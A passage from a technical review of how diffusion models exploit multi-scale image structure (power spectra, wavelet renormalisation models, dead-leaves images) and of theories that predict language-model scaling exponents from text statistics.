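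The researchers repeated the main test on 10,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, using 40 labelled attributes such as "bald" to estimate how typical each face was. The model again copied typical faces earlier than unusual ones and overproduced common attributes before it began to copy. An image counted as a copy only if it was at least three times closer to one training image than to the next closest. Typical faces have more near neighbours, so this rule should make their copies harder to detect, which strengthens the result. However, the 40 attributes form a flat list, so the test confirms the effect of typicality but cannot show whether the level at which rare features occur matters.

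## Image structure across scales that is not a tree

Forward-backward experiments do not settle whether photographs contain a tree of parts or only regularities at many scales. Several image models that assume no tree reproduce many statistics of natural images. One also provides a different explanation of how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

### Why denoising runs from coarse to fine

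Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Slow waves describe the broad layout, and fast waves describe fine detail. In photographs, the average power of a wave with frequency ω is roughly

P(ω) ∝ |ω|^(−β).

If β is 2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. As in the Gaussian random field, noise hides the fine waves first. During denoising, each fourfold drop in noise power doubles the highest frequency that stands out from the noise. The model therefore determines the layout before the detail. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) uses this order to save computation by raising the resolution as denoising proceeds.

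*Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) measures the order on images of handwritten digits. The researchers split each image into frequency bands and estimated the noise level at which a diffusion model resolves each band. The bands overlapped at first because they share information. After the researchers removed what the coarser bands already explained, the bands appeared one after another from coarse to fine. Many image generators apply diffusion to a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels, but the compressed versions have the same spectrum. *Correcting Guided Diffusion Trajectories with Spectral Alignment* (2026) fitted a power-law curve to the spectrum of the compressed versions of 50,000 photographs, and the curve explained more than 99% of the variation for every generator tested.

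Coarse-to-fine denoising is therefore not evidence of a tree, because the spectrum alone is enough to produce it. But the spectrum leaves out most of what makes a photograph recognisable. Shifting each wave by its own random amount preserves the spectrum but turns the photograph into a cloudy texture. As *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) points out, a power-law spectrum does not make an image Gaussian. A better model has to describe how fine detail depends on coarse structure.

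### Splitting an image into averages and differences

Wavelets separate coarse structure from detail while keeping track of where each detail is. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, works on pairs of neighbouring pixels. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 9, 7, 3 and 5:

1. The averages of the two pairs are 8 and 4. Half the difference within each pair is 1 and −1.
2. The average of 8 and 4 is 6, and half their difference is 2.

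The numbers 6, 2, 1 and −1 are enough to rebuild the whole row. First, 6 + 2 = 8 and 6 − 2 = 4. Then 8 + 1 = 9 and 8 − 1 = 7, while 4 + (−1) = 3 and 4 − (−1) = 5. The standard version divides by √2 instead of 2 at each step, which keeps the sum of squares unchanged.

In a photograph, each block of 2 × 2 pixels gives one average and three differences, which capture vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail. The averages form an image x₁ with half the width and height, and the differences form the detail x̄₁. Repeating this J times leaves a small coarse image x_J. The probability of the original image x is then

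p(x) = p(x_J) · p(x̄_J | x_J) · … · p(x̄₁ | x₁).

This formula holds for any collection of images, with or without a tree, because the split is reversible. It becomes a model of images only with the further assumption that each difference depends on just a few nearby differences and averages.

### The renormalisation group in reverse

Marchand, Ozawa and colleagues took this approach from physics in *Wavelet Conditional Renormalization Group* (2022). The renormalisation group is a method for studying systems that fluctuate at every scale, such as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetisation. In Leo Kadanoff's version, physicists replace each block of neighbouring sites with its average. They then work out the energy function of the averages, which determines how probable each arrangement is, and repeat both steps at larger and larger scales. At a phase transition, the energy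 function stops changing from one scale to the next. Kadanoff's averages are the same as those of the Haar wavelet.

Physicists usually start from a known energy function for the smallest scale and work toward coarser scales, whereas Marchand and colleagues start from examples and work from coarse to fine. They learn how probable each set of differences is, given the averages. To generate a new field, they sample a tiny coarse image, sample the differences that go with it, combine the two into a larger image, and repeat.

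Methods that update a field site by site become extremely slow near a phase transition because distant sites are correlated. Working one scale at a time avoids this slowdown. If β is 2 and an image is 1,024 pixels wide, its highest frequency is about 512 times its lowest, so the power of its waves varies by a factor of about 260,000. Within one wavelet scale, the frequency varies only about twofold and the power about fourfold. Marchand and colleagues prove that this variation stays within fixed bounds at every scale, given a power-law spectrum, suitable wavelets, and differences rescaled to equal variance. The differences are then correlated only over short distances. The theorem covers only correlations between pairs of values, and they do not prove that sampling stays fast for fields that are not Gaussian, though it did in their simulations.

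One of these simulations used the φ⁴ model, a standard model of a magnet. Each site on a grid tends towards one of two opposite values, and neighbouring sites tend to have similar values. Marchand and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 simulated grids of 32 × 32 sites. At the phase transition, the generated fields looked like the originals and had nearly the same distribution of values, and the learned energy function closely matched the original. The method also reproduced simulated maps of how dark matter distorts the images of distant galaxies, including the maps' rare bright peaks. The energy function for these maps needed terms at every scale, whereas local terms were enough for the magnet.

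The φ⁴ model shows that structure at many scales does not imply a tree. Near its phase transition, the model fluctuates at every scale, yet its energy function has terms only for single sites and neighbouring pairs, and no unit consists of smaller units.

Lempereur and Mallat (2024), in *Hierarchic Flows to Estimate and Sample High-dimensional Probabilities*, extend the method to harder systems such as turbulent fluids, where distant places and different scales affect one another strongly. They describe these interactions by applying a second wavelet transform to the magnitudes of the coefficients from the first. For an image of d pixels, the number of terms grows as log³ d, while standard polynomial models need d² or d³. They generated images of two-dimensional turbulence and of dark matter. They also argue that large systems usually have several overlapping hierarchies rather than a single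 tree, as in a company where a project connects employees from different departments.

*Overcoming critical slowing down in frustrated spin systems by learned multiscale sampling* (2026) applies the method to magnets whose interactions conflict, so no arrangement satisfies them all. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026) uses the resemblance between photographs and systems at a phase transition to design a diffusion model whose noise process follows the order of the scales, whereas standard diffusion models treat all scales alike when they add noise.

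### Generating faces from local rules

The physical fields have the same statistics everywhere, but a face has eyes in one place and a mouth in another. *Learning Multi-Scale Local Conditional Probability Models of Images* (Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether local rules across scales can describe faces too, replacing the energy functions with small convolutional networks. One network processes the whole coarse image, and the others estimate the differences at each finer scale from a small window around each position.

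They first removed noise from photographs of celebrities' faces, 160 × 160 pixels in size, with a coarse image of 40 × 40. They compared the wavelet method with ordinary denoising networks that see only a window of pixels:

- The wavelet method did almost as well with 9 × 9 windows as with 43 × 43. With 5 × 5 windows, it did worse only when there was little noise.
- The ordinary networks did much worse as the window shrank, especially when there was a lot of noise.
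- With a lot of noise, the wavelet method with 5 × 5 windows beat the ordinary network with a 43 × 43 window.

The results were similar when Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated faces of 320 × 320 pixels. The wavelet method, with 13 × 13 windows, refined a 40 × 40 coarse image into a coherent face. An ordinary network with a 40 × 40 window produced a texture with patches that resembled parts of faces. The wavelet images were less realistic than those of the best diffusion models of the time, but those models had over a billion parameters, while the wavelet method used networks with 600,000 parameters for the coarse image and 200,000 for the details.

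These results suggest another structure that might make images learnable. Like a hierarchy, the wavelet method relates distant pixels through local rules, but it needs no tree. The rules can be local because a window at a coarse scale covers a large area. With 9 × 9 windows, each prediction depends on 4 × 9 × 9 = 324 numbers regardless of image size, whereas a 320 × 320 image has 102,400 pixels.

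The explanation is incomplete. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that 324 dimensions are still too many to explain learning from a realistic number of examples. The coarse 40 × 40 image is also large enough to show the eyes, nose and mouth, and the network that models it isn't restricted to local windows. The experiment shows that the fine details of a face follow local rules once its layout is known, but it doesn't explain how a network learns the layout, which is where a tree of parts would matter most. All the faces were cropped and centred, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues expect more varied photographs to need a much larger network for the coarse image.

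### Overlapping shapes and networks trained on them

Dead-leaves images have objects and edges, but their objects have no parts. *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* works through an example with 3 × 3 pixels. The program draws three discs in order from front to back, with radii of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8, and assigns each pixel to the first disc that contains it. From top to bottom, the rows of pixels belong to discs 2 1 1, 2 1 1 and 2 2 3. Disc 3 is the largest, but only one of its pixels is visible. The program then gives each disc a random colour and can add texture.

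In dead-leaves images, pixels on the same disc share a colour, so they are correlated, and discs of many sizes extend this correlation over many scales. Discs that cover one another also produce sharp edges and T-junctions, where one edge stops at another. The Gaussian control had neither, so dead-leaves images would make a stronger control.

Theis, Hosseini and Bethge (2011), in *Mixtures of conditional Gaussian scale mixtures applied to multiscale image representations*, trained a multi-scale model on photographs and on images of overlapping shapes. In both cases, the model generated images with correlations more complex than those between pairs of pixels. A multi-scale model's good fit to photographs is therefore weak evidence either way about whether they contain nested parts.

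According to *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images*, several groups, including Baradad and colleagues in 2021, have also trained vision networks on dead-leaves images and obtained promising results compared with other synthetic training data. This suggests that a network can learn useful visual features from images without nested parts. But the comparison with other synthetic data does not show how much of what networks learn from photographs could come from overlapping shapes alone. One way to find out would be to repeat Passi and colleagues' layer-by-layer training on dead-leaves images. If the resulting channels still responded to photographed objects, nested parts in the training images could not be the reason.

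### Whether wavelet models rule out a tree

The models describe different units and relate distant places in different ways.

| Model | Units | What relates distant places | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree grammar | Objects and their parts | A common ancestor | Smooth variation in shape and shading |
| Wavelet model | Averages and differences of pixels | Coarser versions of the image | Explicit objects |
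| Dead leaves | Independent opaque shapes | Lying on the same shape | Parts within a shape |

A tree describes the dependencies between image blocks poorly, even though repeated averaging builds each block from smaller ones. Suppose we divide a row of eight pixels into halves and each half into pairs. In a tree built on these blocks, the third and fourth pixels share a parent, but the fourth and fifth, which are also adjacent, are related only through the root. Photographs have no such boundaries, and a contour can cross from one block to the next. Wavelet models therefore let each difference depend on its neighbours as well as on the coarser image, and these dependencies form a mesh with loops.

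*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* accepts that the wavelet dependencies are not tree-like, but argues that this may be due to the choice of hidden variables. Wavelet coefficients belong to fixed positions, whereas an eye can appear anywhere in an image. For example, suppose a grammar produces a unit "xy" that can start at any position in a string. If we cut the string into fixed pairs, "x" will sometimes end one pair and "y" begin the next. Those two pairs then depend on each other directly, even though a tree produced the string. Loops among wavelet coefficients are therefore compatible with a tree of movable parts.

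The reply removes an objection to a tree but is not evidence for one. Such evidence would have to show that photographs have hidden variables that depend on each other in a tree structure. The same tree is unlikely to fit every photograph. *Dynamic Trees* (2013) argues that scenes differ in how their objects are organised, and that unrelated objects should have separate trees.

In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) train a small diffusion model that learns both its hidden variables, which represent image features, and the links between pairs of them, with no tree imposed. Trained on natural scenes, the model learned edge-like features and linked those that lie along a common line, which allows it to restore broken contours. Many other hidden variables lost their connection to the pixels and affected the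 image only through the remaining variables. Yun and colleagues describe these as essentially a hierarchical representation that appears to keep distant features consistent. This suggests that natural images have more than one level, although the links within a level still form a mesh.

Sclocchi and colleagues regard the tree and the spectrum as complementary, because the spectrum describes the geometry of the pixels and the tree describes objects and their parts. An eye is low in the tree, but it contains low spatial frequencies as well as high ones, so its general shape can survive noise that erases fine texture. Some results are therefore hard to interpret. In one forward-backward experiment, a leopard became a butterfly with the same colours and black spots, which could be reused parts or just patches of colour that survived the noise.

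Even a hierarchy of meaning need not be a tree of parts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Nested Diffusion Models Using Hierarchical Latent Priors*, generate an image through a series of increasingly detailed representations, starting with a short description of its content. Each representation describes the whole image, so the levels form a chain.

### What a synthetic image task would need

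In the Random Hierarchy Model, a symbol higher in the tree always covers a larger region, even in the sparse version, where symbols can shift. A network that only combines small regions into larger ones will therefore seem to follow the tree. To distinguish it from a network that has learned the tree, an image task must vary the size of the region independently of the symbol's level.

One design would place 16 discs of random sizes on a dead-leaves background, each with one of eight surface patterns. Read from left to right, the patterns would form a string from the four-level grammar with eight classes, eight symbols and eight rules per symbol. This grammar generates every possible string with equal probability, so the images would have the same statistics as images with random patterns, and only the labels would depend on the tree. Researchers could then train a second network on the same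 images with labels that don't depend on the tree, such as which pattern covers the largest area.

The test would be to replace one pair of patterns with another. A network that has learned the tree should respond less when the two pairs are synonymous than when they are not, even if both replacements change the image equally. The network trained on area should show no such difference on average. Both networks would see the same images, so the spectrum could not explain a difference between them.

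Diffusion models learn without labels, so their version of the task would need a grammar that forbids some strings. The control images would have the same pattern frequencies and the same correlations between every pair of positions as the grammar's images, but would otherwise be as random as possible. A model that had learned only these correlations would often break the grammar's higher-level rules, and researchers could count the violations at each level.

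The patterns would also have to be easy to read, with no disc covering another's pattern. Researchers could then use belief propagation on the string to calculate the best possible performance. Calculating it from the pixels of ordinary dead-leaves images is rarely practical, because even a 10 × 10 image can be divided into regions in about 4.7 × 10¹¹⁵ ways. The exact method in *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* can handle only nine or ten pixels at a time.

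## Predicting language-model learning curves from the statistics of text

Language models improve in a regular way as engineers train them on more text. The loss on new text falls roughly as a power of the number of training tokens P:

loss ≈ L_∞ + constant · P^(−α).

Engineers use such scaling laws to decide how much data to collect, but they can usually find the exponent α only by training models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict α from two measurable properties of the text. Their theory borrows one idea from the work on artificial grammars but does not use a grammar. The idea is that a small training set acts like a short context, because noise hides the correlations between distant tokens.

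### The prediction horizon

One of the two properties is how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, which is the average uncertainty left to an ideal predictor that sees only those n tokens. H_n can only fall as n grows, and the theory assumes that it approaches its limit as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

The other property is how quickly tokens become unrelated as the distance between them grows. The matrix C(n) contains the correlations, measured as in the artificial grammars, between all pairs of vocabulary items n positions apart. Its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern of association in the matrix, and the theory assumes that this value falls as n^(−β). The exponent α then follows in four steps:

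1. With P training tokens, the sampling error in C(n) is about 1/√P.
2. A learner can detect an association at distance n only if n^(−β) exceeds this error. That takes about n^(2β) tokens.
3. A training set of P tokens therefore reveals associations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). This distance is the prediction horizon, the longest stretch of preceding text that the model can use.
4. If the model makes good use of everything within its horizon, its excess loss is the horizon raised to the power −γ, which is P^(−γ/(2β)).

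The formula agrees with the earlier result for transformers on an artificial grammar with 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, each producing a pair of symbols. In that grammar, doubling the distance divides the correlation by 8 and the excess entropy by 4, so β is 3 and γ is 2. The formula therefore predicts an exponent of 2/(2 × 3) = 1/3.

Step 4 assumes that learning within the horizon is fast. Suppose that once a model can detect associations at distance n, its error in using them falls as P^(−δ). Summing these errors over the horizon gives an overall exponent equal to the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). If δ is larger, the model has nearly finished learning from nearby tokens by the time it detects more distant ones, so the growth of the horizon limits the overall rate of learning. If δ is smaller, the model is still learning to use the nearby tokens, and the statistics of the text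 no longer determine the exponent.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect shallow networks, kernel methods and tables of word-sequence counts to be slow in this sense, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length. Their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 10³⁹ contexts of ten tokens.

### Predictions for TinyStories and WikiText

They tested the formula on TinyStories, which contains short stories generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, which contains Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on subsets of different sizes from each dataset. They also checked that larger networks would not do better, to make sure that only the amount of data limited the loss.

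Counting pairs of tokens gives β directly, but counting cannot give γ because most contexts of more than a few tokens occur at most once. The researchers instead estimated γ from the losses of trained models. A model's average loss with n tokens of context is never below H_n, and it approaches H_n as the training set grows. They fitted γ to the losses at short context lengths, where adding training data had nearly stopped changing the loss.

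| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, fall of entropy with context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, fall of correlation with distance | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, all training sets in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

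The predicted exponents are 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141 for WikiText. According to the theory, ten times as much data extends the horizon 3.7-fold on TinyStories and 3.4-fold on WikiText, and reduces the excess loss by 35% and 28%, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlap the predictions. On TinyStories, the measured exponent decreases as the fit includes larger training sets. This is consistent with the theory, since the horizon eventually reaches the longest context the network accepts.

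The agreement is more convincing for TinyStories than for WikiText. The WikiText value of γ comes from only three context lengths, and β from six distances up to 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations fall at a different rate. The range within two standard errors of the WikiText prediction is 0.09 to 0.19, which includes the TinyStories prediction. Because the two datasets have such similar exponents, they cannot show that the exponent changes with the statistics of the text.

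### Learning curves for each context length

A more detailed test looks at the loss for each context length separately. If the theory is right, all these learning curves have the same shape:

L_n(P) = n^(−γ) · ℓ(P/n^(2β)),

where ℓ is one function for every n. On TinyStories, for example, the curve for 20 tokens of context should be the curve for 10 tokens, moved to 3.4 times as much data and lowered by 20%. When the researchers undid these shifts, the curves for the GPT-2-style networks fell onto a single curve on both datasets, and did so for two different ways of representing position. The match became visibly worse when they moved β outside its error range.

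A LLaMA-style transformer trained only on TinyStories fits the prediction less well. Its curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would give an exponent of 0.25, but the network's overall loss was compatible with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. The estimates of γ were more consistent. They agreed across the GPT-2 and LLaMA designs, Mamba (which is not a transformer) and infini-gram (which looks up matching passages in the training text), so γ does seem to be a property of the text.

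They also checked the assumption of fast learning on TinyStories, for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Using training sets at least ten times larger than the detection threshold, they estimated the limit each loss was approaching. The gap between the loss and its limit shrank faster than P^(−0.185) at every context length.

### Whether the exponents omit a floor

The theory describes the loss above its floor, but the main fits use the whole loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that this can change an exponent considerably. If ten times as much data lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.5, a power law fitted to the whole loss has an exponent of 0.08. If the floor is 1.5, the loss above it falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the exponent is 0.18.

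The test of the formula is still partly valid despite this objection. Both γ and the measured exponent come from losses with no floor subtracted, and if the horizon grows as P^(1/(2β)), the slopes of the two curves are related in the same way whatever the floor is. But the values 0.185 and 0.141 are then local slopes, which may not hold for much larger training sets and are not comparable with exponents from studies that subtract a floor. The check on fast learning is also inconsistent, because it subtracts a limit from the loss at each context length but compares the result with an exponent measured without subtracting a floor. A larger true value of γ would make that check harder to pass.

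### How far the horizon reaches

At the largest training sets, the prediction horizon was a few tens of tokens, enough for a few short sentences. English has structure over much longer stretches. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses language models to estimate conditional entropy and finds that, in many kinds of text, the entropy keeps falling as context grows to at least 10,000 characters, roughly 2,000 words. Claude Shannon had earlier asked people to guess the next letter of a text, and he interpreted the results as showing a plateau at around 100 characters.

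The WikiText correlations depart from the fitted power law after 32 tokens, so there is little reason to extrapolate the law to much longer horizons. If it did continue unchanged, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 2,000 would take about 2,700 times as much data, which commercial training sets, with trillions of tokens, could provide.

### What the formula implies about hierarchy

The formula does not include grammar, levels or hidden symbols, so any text with the same γ and β should give the same exponent, provided that networks learn quickly within the horizon. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues suggest that a hidden hierarchy could produce the power-law correlations, citing Lin and Tegmark's proof that context-free grammars can do so.

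That proof gives limited support, because Lin and Tegmark show power-law correlations for only some context-free grammars. The simplest ones, which generate a sentence from left to right, have correlations that fall exponentially. Power-law correlations can also arise without a grammar, as they do in physical systems near a phase transition. Lin and Tegmark also note that markup seems to supply much of the long-range information in their Wikipedia sample, so some correlations in a corpus may have little to do with language.

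The short horizon further weakens the link to hierarchy. Within a few tens of tokens, the relevant trees are mostly those of single sentences, and the assumptions of Lin and Tegmark's argument failed for such trees in WikiText-103, the same corpus. Nakaishi and colleagues also fitted a context-free grammar to newspaper sentences and generated 13 million trees from it, but even these were too small to show the exponential fall that the proof predicts at large tree distances. The learning-curve experiments did not reach distances long enough to involve any larger hierarchy of paragraphs and chapters.

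Another grammar-based explanation concerns long contexts. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) assumes that after a long stretch of text, a reader's remaining gains come mostly from learning the rules of that particular text. The paper derives how entropy should fall as the reader infers those rules, and compares the resulting curve with the losses of four language models. The curve has several adjustable parameters, so even a close fit would be weak evidence for an underlying grammar.

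The speed of learning within the horizon may be a better clue. A network can see only a tiny fraction of the 10³⁹ possible ten-token contexts, so it must treat many contexts as equivalent. In the artificial grammars, networks do this by grouping synonyms. Real text must also have some structure that lets networks generalise across contexts, but the measured exponents do not show whether that structure is a tree.

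### Power-law learning curves without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues show that a network's loss can follow a power law even when the data contains no power laws. They built a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, and generated sequences by repeatedly moving to a randomly chosen neighbour. The next node depends only on the current one, and correlations fall exponentially with distance along the sequence. When two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node, the loss above its minimum possible value still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75. Estimating the probabilities by counting transitions would give an exponent of 1.

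This is consistent with the horizon theory. In a random walk, a context of more than one node does not improve prediction, so all the improvement comes from learning within the horizon, where δ sets the exponent. But it means that a power-law learning curve is not evidence of power-law correlations, let alone of a hierarchy.

Their experiments with text are a more direct challenge. They trained two-layer transformers, with the same settings and a context of 50 tokens, on web text and on simplified imitations of it:

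| Training sequences | Data exponent |
|---|---|
| Each token drawn using only the one before it | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.41 |

Removing all dependence beyond the previous token changed the exponent by only 0.14. Changing the network and its settings had about as large an effect. On real web text, the exponent was 0.36 with four layers and 0.51 with two layers, a longer context and a different parameterisation. If the statistics of text alone set the exponent, it should not depend on these choices. But these networks were small and passed through the data only once, which ties the number of training steps to the amount of data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues made many passes and tuned the number of passes for each training set, so their curves are a cleaner measure of what the data allows.

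In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) offer another explanation. They argue that for almost any text, the loss falls as the number of training steps to the power −1/3. They attribute this to the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the predicted probabilities approach near-certainty, the gradients shrink and learning slows. When every step uses new text, the same exponent applies to the amount of data. The law fits published losses from several families of language models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla, for which direct estimates of the data exponent are 0.28 and 0.37. On this account, the text affects how high the loss curve lies but not how steeply it falls.

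### Starting from Zipf's law

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives a limit on learning from the unequal frequencies of words. His main example, the Santa Fe process, is a text made of statements such as "coin 17 shows heads". Each coin was tossed once and its result never changes. The writer picks coins independently, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so a few coins come up constantly and most are rare. The derivation has three steps:

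1. Because rare coins keep turning up, the number of different coins mentioned in t statements grows as t^b, with b between 0 and 1. For words, this is called Heaps' law.
2. A reader cannot predict a coin's result at its first mention. These surprises add about t^b to the total entropy of the text, which is Hilberg's hypothesis.
3. After t statements, the share that concern a new coin is about t^(b−1), so the excess loss cannot fall faster than that.

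The text has no tree structure, and the order of its statements does not matter. The arithmetic is the same as for classifiers on grammars with power-law rule frequencies. Dębowski proves the last step for a much wider class of texts than the coin example, but only as a bound. Estimates from text compression put b at about 0.8, so the exponent should be at most 0.2. Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.095 in an early, influential study of scaling laws.

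Dębowski notes that his derivation does not need the correlations to decay as a power law, but the two theories are closely related. If the total entropy contains a term t^b, the conditional entropy approaches its limit as n^(b−1), so γ equals 1 − b. His bound then limits the learning-curve exponent to at most γ, because a model trained on P tokens cannot gain more information than those tokens contain. The horizon theory predicts a smaller exponent, γ/(2β), whenever β is above 1/2, as it is in both datasets. The compression estimate of b would limit the exponent to 0.2, but Barkeshli and colleagues found exponents of 0.36 to 0.51 for web text. Either that estimate of b is too high, or fits over a limited range of data do not give the long-run exponent.

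Zipf's law may also help explain why larger models do better. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how loss falls with width for a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, and the derived curves closely match measurements on two text collections. This result concerns model size rather than the amount of data, so it is not an alternative to the horizon theory. It shows that a theory can match curves from real text while ignoring nearly all of the text's structure.

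### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The simplest test would use many more corpora, including other languages and computer code, and estimate the floor of the loss in each. The exponents should vary with γ/(2β) if the horizon theory is right, but stay near 1/3 if Liu and Gore are right. Another useful test would vary the number of training steps while keeping the text fixed, since the horizon theory predicts that extra steps eventually stop helping without new data.

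To test whether the horizon or Zipf's law explains the learning curve, researchers could cut a corpus into blocks of eight tokens and shuffle the blocks. Word frequencies would stay the same, but correlations between blocks would disappear. According to the horizon theory, the loss should stop following its usual power law once the horizon reaches eight tokens. If rare words and phrases drive the improvement, the loss should keep falling slowly as the network trains on more of them. Researchers could also take two networks trained on different amounts of ordinary text and limit the context of both to the horizon of the network trained on less text. This would remove most of the other network's advantage if it came from distant tokens, but not if it came from knowing more rare words.

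To test for a hierarchy, which none of these experiments would do, researchers could build two artificial corpora with the same γ and β, only one of which comes from a tree. If learning within the horizon is fast, the formula predicts the same exponent for both, so researchers could not distinguish the corpora by their loss curves. They would have to look for a difference inside the networks, for example in their synonymic sensitivity.
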